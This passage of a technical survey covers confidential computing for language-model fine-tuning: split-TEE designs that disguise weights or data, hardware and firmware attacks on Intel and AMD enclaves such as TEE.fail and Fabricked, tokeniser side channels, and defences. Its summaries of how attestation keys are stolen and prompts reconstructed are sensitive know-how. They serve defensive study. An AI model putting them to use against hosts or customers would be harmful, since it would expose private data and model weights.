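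ObfuscaTune, which isn't one of the seven designs, uses rotations that mix all the numbers in a column. This hides more but requires much more computation in the TEE. In GPT-2, if each token has d numbers, multiplying by all the weights in a block takes 12d² multiplications per token. Applying and removing the rotations takes at least another 4d², all inside the TEE. The TEE therefore does at least a quarter of these multiplications, although it holds only about 5% of the weights.

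The random matrices also take up space. Each one has 2.56 million entries in GPT2-XL, so using four different matrices for each of the 48 blocks would require about 490 million numbers, nearly a third of the number of weights in the model. Frikha and colleagues allow every block to use the same matrices, which avoids this.

### Newer designs that hide only the data or the adapter

Hiding the data is easier if the base weights are public. Slalom, a 2019 design for older neural networks, adds random numbers r to a token's numbers x before sending them to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W and returns (x + r)W. The TEE then subtracts rW, which it can calculate before the data arrives. With suitable whole-number arithmetic, x + r reveals nothing about x as long as r stays secret and the TEE uses it only once. If the TEE reuses r, the host can subtract one message from another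 to get x₁ − x₂. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in designs that generate their random numbers in advance.

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adapts Slalom to language models by using differential privacy to decide how much noise to add. This avoids the loss of accuracy from converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. The paper's attack reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy when no noise was added, but did little better than guessing common words when it was. SpliTEE ran nearly twice as fast as a model entirely inside an Intel CPU's TEE, though a GPU with a confidential mode would be a tougher comparison.

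GELO, Belikov and Fedotov's design, instead mixes the numbers of different tokens together, using a new random matrix A for every batch. If H holds one token per row, the GPU sees U = AH. When A is orthogonal,

UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH

This leak resembles the one in ObfuscaTune, but HᵀH shows how the model's internal numbers vary together across the batch, not how similar individual tokens are. Belikov and Fedotov suggest using a non-orthogonal A or adding large random rows to each batch. Making about 5% of the rows random defeated the standard statistical attacks they tried.

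PKUS, a design from December 2025, protects only the adapter. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes its use by a company that wants to sell access to its expertise without giving it away. The company trains an adapter on its own machines, removes the least important parts and loads the rest into a TEE at the service that runs the base model. An ordinary GPU does most of the computation and gets the adapter's contribution from the TEE. The company can withdraw the adapter at any time.

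PKUS was 8.1 to 11.9 times as fast as running everything in a CPU's TEE or using a simple split, and about as accurate as ordinary LoRA. The training data never leaves the company, but PKUS therefore can't help a company that needs to train on someone else's hardware. Its GPU is untrusted, so customers can't assume that their questions are private. The host may also be able to learn the adapter from the numbers entering and leaving the TEE, as in the attack described in *VeilTune*.

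### Do GPUs with a confidential mode remove the need?

Most fine-tuning jobs have little reason to run partly outside the TEE when a recent GPU can protect the whole job. ObfuscaTune made training GPT2-XL take 4.3 times as long, while published slowdowns for protecting a whole job on recent GPUs are mostly around 10%. The models and hardware differ, and ObfuscaTune's slowdown might be smaller for models with larger layers. But Frikha and colleagues themselves suggest running the protected part on GPUs with TEE support. A customer whose job fits on such a GPU would probably finish sooner by running everything there, and would not reveal disguised weights or readable queries to the host.

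Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that Nvidia has published few details of its confidential mode, which makes it hard to analyse, and that it may offer weaker protection than a CPU's TEE. These concerns are fair, but a split design gives the outside GPU no hardware protection at all, so only the disguise protects everything sent there.

Size is a better reason to split a model, since training a leading model from scratch takes more than one machine, as Jin and colleagues point out. But most adapter training fits on one machine with eight B200s.

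Splitting could also help a cloud company that has a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones, the situation GELO is meant for. In a small test on one machine, GELO added 20–30% to the time for most batch sizes. In a fuller prototype, with one GPU standing in for the TEE and three others sharing the work, speed fell from 3,679 tokens per second to 669. Nearly all the delay came from moving data between the GPUs, and Belikov and Fedotov expect better software to reduce it.

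Phones, cars and AI chips without a confidential mode still need other protection. The most promising approach for a data owner tuning an open-weight model on such hardware is to add fresh random numbers, as Slalom does, because its security doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. The base weights also stay fixed while an adapter trains, so the TEE could prepare its corrections in advance. A full design would also have to hide the gradients, and SpliTEE and GELO have so far covered only running finished models.

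## How have trusted execution environments been broken?

Running a whole job on a GPU with a confidential mode avoids the weaknesses of disguised weights, but the data and the model are only as safe as the hardware. Since October 2025, researchers have shown how to read protected memory and forge attestation reports on both Intel and AMD processors. Updates fix most software-only attacks, but no update can fix TEE.fail, which uses a cheap device attached to the memory. This is a serious problem for anyone who distrusts the company that runs the machine.

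### Attacks through the host's software

A host can't normally read a confidential virtual machine's memory, but it still starts the virtual machine, describes the hardware to it and decides when it runs. A dishonest host can abuse any of these powers.

In BadAML, an attack from 2025, the host hides malicious code in the tables that describe the computer's hardware to the operating system. The operating system inside the TEE then runs this code with access to all its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the startup measurements leave these tables out, so the attestation report looks normal. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the cloud company sets it up that way. However, Google doesn't publish signed values for customers to compare these measurements with, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post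 by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

Sharing a processor core can also expose a virtual machine to attack. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues attacked AMD's confidential virtual machines by changing the stack pointer, which tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. This can corrupt the program's data or make the program run the wrong instructions. AMD has issued updates against the attack.

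Intel's design has had serious flaws too. In 2025 Google and Intel jointly reviewed the software that manages Intel's confidential virtual machines, focusing on new features such as moving a virtual machine to another computer while it runs. The new version had 34,862 more lines of code than the original. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that gave the host full control of a confidential virtual machine and four that leaked the managing software's own memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. But the flaws were in the latest release at the time, so a customer who insisted on fully updated software would still have been exposed.

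### Flaws in AMD's firmware

AMD's chips contain a small separate processor that sets up the memory protection and signs attestation reports. If a host can give this security processor false information or run its own code on it, the rest of the protection fails.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that changes how the chip routes messages between its parts. The security processor then proceeds as if it had set up the protection when it hadn't. This lets the host read and write the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, without physical access to the hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score that counts harm to integrity but none to confidentiality. That seems too low, because the attack can read a customer's memory.

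The same research group at ETH Zurich found two related problems. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows how an attacker can make the security processor write values of the attacker's choice. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* (June 2026) describes how a host can, with precise timing, make a virtual machine lose recent changes to its memory.

Shen and Qin found a flaw that is harder to repair. Each AMD chip has a root secret, and the keys that sign attestation reports depend on both this secret and the firmware version. With four versions, the chain would look like this, where R is the root secret and H is a hash function:

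| Firmware version | Secret it receives |
|---|---|
| 4 | R |
| 3 | H(R) |
| 2 | H(H(R)) |
| 1 | H(H(H(R))) |

Version 2 of the firmware can calculate version 1's secret by hashing its own once more, but it can't reverse the hash to get version 3's. A host that installs old, flawed firmware and steals its secret therefore can't use it to forge a signed report from newer firmware.

This protection depends on keeping the root secret, R, confidential. Shen and Qin extracted R from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors using only software. A host that does this can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version doesn't protect a customer from that host.

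AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. This answer is weak because a dishonest host can reinstall the old firmware, and AMD designed the chain of secrets to protect users of newer versions from old firmware. A data owner who distrusts the host should probably not use these processors.

### TEE.fail: reading keys from encrypted memory

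The TEE.fail attack, which researchers disclosed on October 28, 2025, requires both control of the host's software and physical access to the machine. It works because server processors encrypt their main memory in such a way that the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program writes 0, then 7, then 0 again to one memory location. Someone watching the wires to the memory might see the encrypted values 4F, C2 and 4F. They can tell that the first and third values are equal without decrypting anything. If they know that the program starts by writing 0, they will recognise a 0 whenever 4F appears at that location again. By collecting more known values, they can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their originals for that location.

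Encryption that mixes in a new value each time would prevent this. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers were stronger in this respect, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel weakened the encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000 because they used second-hand parts and an outdated recording instrument.

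They used the device to steal the key that an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports. For each signature, the software splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted table entries and saw which ones the software read back, which revealed the pieces. Observing a single signing operation was enough to work out the key.

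The machine was fully up to date and still had valid certificates from Intel, so the researchers could sign any report they liked on any computer, even one without a TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check at the highest trust level.

In the hospital's fine-tuning job, a dishonest host could forge a report containing the agreed measurements and the fingerprint of the host's own public key. The hospital's software would accept the report and encrypt the dataset key with that public key, so the host could decrypt it. The vendor would hand over its model key in the same way.

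A feature of AMD's newest processors had blocked earlier attacks of this kind by stopping the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't hide the traffic on the wires. Chuang and colleagues used their device to extract signing keys from a program running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap also recorded encrypted memory traffic and stole an Intel signing key, in under 45 minutes and for under $1,000. Battering RAM used a device that redirects memory accesses, letting the attacker reach protected memory through a second address. Both worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in current servers. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

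### Why TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation

A genuine report from an Nvidia GPU shows only that a real GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. The data's owners rely on software inside the CPU's TEE to ensure that this GPU is the one processing their data. The researchers told SecurityWeek (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*) that the confidential virtual machine is the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system.

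If the CPU's report is forged, nothing reliable connects the GPU's report to the job. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation. The applications were built on dstack, the software that Phala and NEAR AI use.

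The attack didn't involve stealing Nvidia's keys or reading a protected GPU's memory. A dishonest host doesn't need to do either if the owners send it the keys to the data and the model.

### What the chipmakers replied

Intel and AMD both responded that their TEEs aren't designed to stop physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. Nvidia's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks either.

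AMD sometimes releases fixes even for attacks it considers out of scope, as it did for another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the chipmakers' position. Physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", he wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Whether he is right depends on whom the customer distrusts:

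- An intruder who breaks in over the network has no physical access, so the chipmakers' limits make little difference.
- An administrator who works remotely is in the same position, unless a colleague in the data centre helps.
- A cloud company that decides to spy on a customer owns the machine and can attach whatever it likes.

With a TEE, the customer therefore has to trust fewer people at the cloud company, but still has to trust the company itself. This protection is probably enough for many hospitals and banks.

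A vendor that installs its closed model in a customer's building is at greater risk, because the customer has as much time alone with the machine as it needs. The price of a $1,000 device won't deter a customer if the weights are worth millions.

### Attacks on GPUs in 2026

*GPUBreach* (2026) also attacks Nvidia's GPUs directly, though not their confidential mode. It uses Rowhammer, a technique that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them. The attack changes the tables that control which program may use which part of the GPU's memory, and it can then take control of the CPU. The paper demonstrates the full attack on only one GPU.

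*PAGE404* (2026) found that when a cloud company divides one of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips among several customers, their sections still share some internal hardware, which weakens the isolation between them. A customer who rents whole GPUs avoids this problem. Reviewers noted that the paper's attacks had not recovered a language model's inputs or outputs.

The lack of a direct attack on the GPU's confidential mode is only weak evidence that it is secure, because the system is difficult to inspect, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found. TEE.fail showed that even a perfectly secure GPU would depend on the security of the CPU beside it.

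### Leaks that need no decryption

Encryption does not hide a message's size or time of arrival. A chatbot that sends its answer piece by piece reveals roughly how long each piece is, and an internet provider can see this without any access to the host. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, collects three papers on such leaks. One of them tested random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets as defenses. Each helped, but none gave complete protection.

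A host can also watch which parts of memory a program uses. The calculations inside a language model reveal little this way, because multiplying by the weights takes the same steps whatever the text is. Tokenisation, the first stage, reveals more, because it converts text into numbers by looking up entries in tables, and the text determines which entries it reads.

The usual tokenization method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pairs. For the letters B, P and E, it might look up B+P and P+E, find that P+E has priority, and join those two. Each lookup accesses a particular memory location. Someone who observes these accesses and knows where the entries are can replay the process and recover the text, even though every entry is encrypted.

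In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts from confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. The attack required control of the host's software but no physical access, and the reconstructed prompts were on average over 90% similar to the originals. Intel responded that programmers can prevent such leaks in their own software (Intel, *TDXRay*, 2026), and AMD called the techniques known and out of scope (AMD, *TDXRay*). *Telescope* (2026) reports another leak from Intel's confidential virtual machines, through performance counters.

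### How OTRO hides the lookups

*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique called oblivious RAM to hide which table entries the tokeniser looks up. The program secretly shuffles the table, so the host sees a lookup but can't tell which entry it was for. If the program needs the same entry again, it takes it from a small private store and reads a dummy entry from the table, so the host never sees a repeated lookup. After a set number of lookups, the program has to shuffle everything again.

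Shuffling is slow, but a tokeniser's tables never change, so OTRO can keep many differently shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. For Llama-3.1-8B it keeps 29 copies, and each serves 16,000 lookups before it needs reshuffling. OTRO also cuts long prompts into chunks so that the GPU can start on one while the CPU tokenises the next.

An earlier form of oblivious RAM made the tokeniser 19.3 times slower and more than tripled the average wait for the first word of an answer. With OTRO, the wait depends on the length of the prompt:

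| Model | 2,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B | 1.8–2.1 times as long | 2–4% shorter |
| Gemma-3-4B | Longer than without protection | Still 1.4–1.9 times as long |

The wait became shorter for long prompts because of the chunks, which the unprotected version didn't use. An unprotected service that also used chunks would presumably be faster still. Gemma-3-4B didn't benefit because the GPU gets through its text faster than the CPU can reshuffle the copies. OTRO needs an extra 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

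OTRO doesn't hide how long a prompt is. When Lee and colleagues tested it with 20,000 known prompts, length alone narrowed the possibilities for a given prompt to the equivalent of about 46 candidates. The exact number of lookups would have narrowed them to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to hide that number, which brings the figure back to about 46. Real prompts are far more varied than a fixed list, so an attacker would usually learn less.

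### Which attacks matter for a training job

Forged attestation is the worst threat to a fine-tuning job because the owners hand over everything at once. A hospital deceived by a forged report would lose its entire collection of letters in a single key exchange, whereas a chat customer would expose one conversation at a time and might notice the problem before the next. The attacker doesn't need to touch the machine during the job, since a signing key stolen months earlier can be used to forge the report.

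Message sizes and timing reveal much less during fine-tuning than when people use the finished model, because a training program processes text in large batches and doesn't send answers back word by word.

Tokenisation is a risk in both cases. A training program that tokenises the letters again on every pass gives the host several chances to watch. But the attack on chat services began with prompts the attackers wrote themselves, which showed them where the table entries were. A host can't normally submit text to a hospital's private training job, though it might still locate some entries if it can guess part of the text, such as a standard letterhead.

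The hospital can remove this risk by tokenising the letters on its own computers before encrypting them. With a closed model, the vendor would have to share its tokeniser, which reveals far less than the weights. If the hospital can't do this, even the older, slower kind of oblivious RAM would probably be acceptable, because nobody is waiting for the first word of an answer. The next step, looking up the numbers that represent each token, should run on the GPU, where Lee and colleagues treat memory accesses as hidden from the host.

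Attacks that only change memory can also harm a training job. A host that could control such an attack precisely might alter a fraud label or the program's settings, and the owners might not notice until the model was in use.

### How much the defences help

Large cloud companies protect their data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An outsider would struggle to attach a device to the right server, and an employee would probably need accomplices. For most customers, this security is the main protection against TEE.fail, but it depends on the company's honesty.

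Guards also can't stop a company from obeying a secret government order. The Ritual developer cites national security letters, which forbid the recipient from telling its customer about the request. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The concern is reasonable, although these letters cover only limited records, so a government that wanted a hospital's dataset would need a different legal power.

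**Known machines and locations.** An ordinary Intel report doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud.

Intel has proposed a standard way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the Ritual developer wrote about it, the necessary software wasn't available, and AMD had announced nothing similar. The Proof of Cloud project sends people to verify machines in person, which is slow. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places.

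These checks are worth demanding because they make a key stolen from a machine outside an approved data centre useless. They don't protect against a host that attacks the machines in its own approved data centre. Using several hosts doesn't solve this, since each one that receives the data is another company that could leak it.

**Patch levels.** The owners can refuse to release their keys unless the attestation report shows recent firmware. AMD lists the minimum values to require for protection against Fabricked, such as 0x1C for the EPYC 9004 series. AMD released the fixes for its main server chips in November and December 2025, more than three months before it published the details, so customers who kept their requirements current were protected by then.

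| Attack or flaw | Affected processors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Firmware update |
| Lost memory changes | AMD EPYC 8004, 9004, 9005 | Firmware update |
| Theft of the root secret | AMD EPYC 7003 | None; avoid these processors |
| The five flaws that Google and Intel found | Intel processors with TDX | TDX module 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor |
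| TDXRay | Intel processors with TDX | Changes to the customer's software |
| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon (fourth and fifth generation) and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC 9005 | No update; physical security |

More fixes are likely. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed another set of flaws, one of which could let an administrator run code on the security processor. The owners should therefore check for new minimum versions before every job.

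**Key rotation.** Resetting an Intel machine to its factory state gives it a new identity. If the hosting company has signed a statement for the new identity only, reports forged with the old key no longer pass. But the company has to know or suspect that the key was stolen, and a thief who still has access to the machine can steal the new one. Resetting also doesn't protect a hospital that has already sent its dataset key to the thief, who can keep a copy of the letters.
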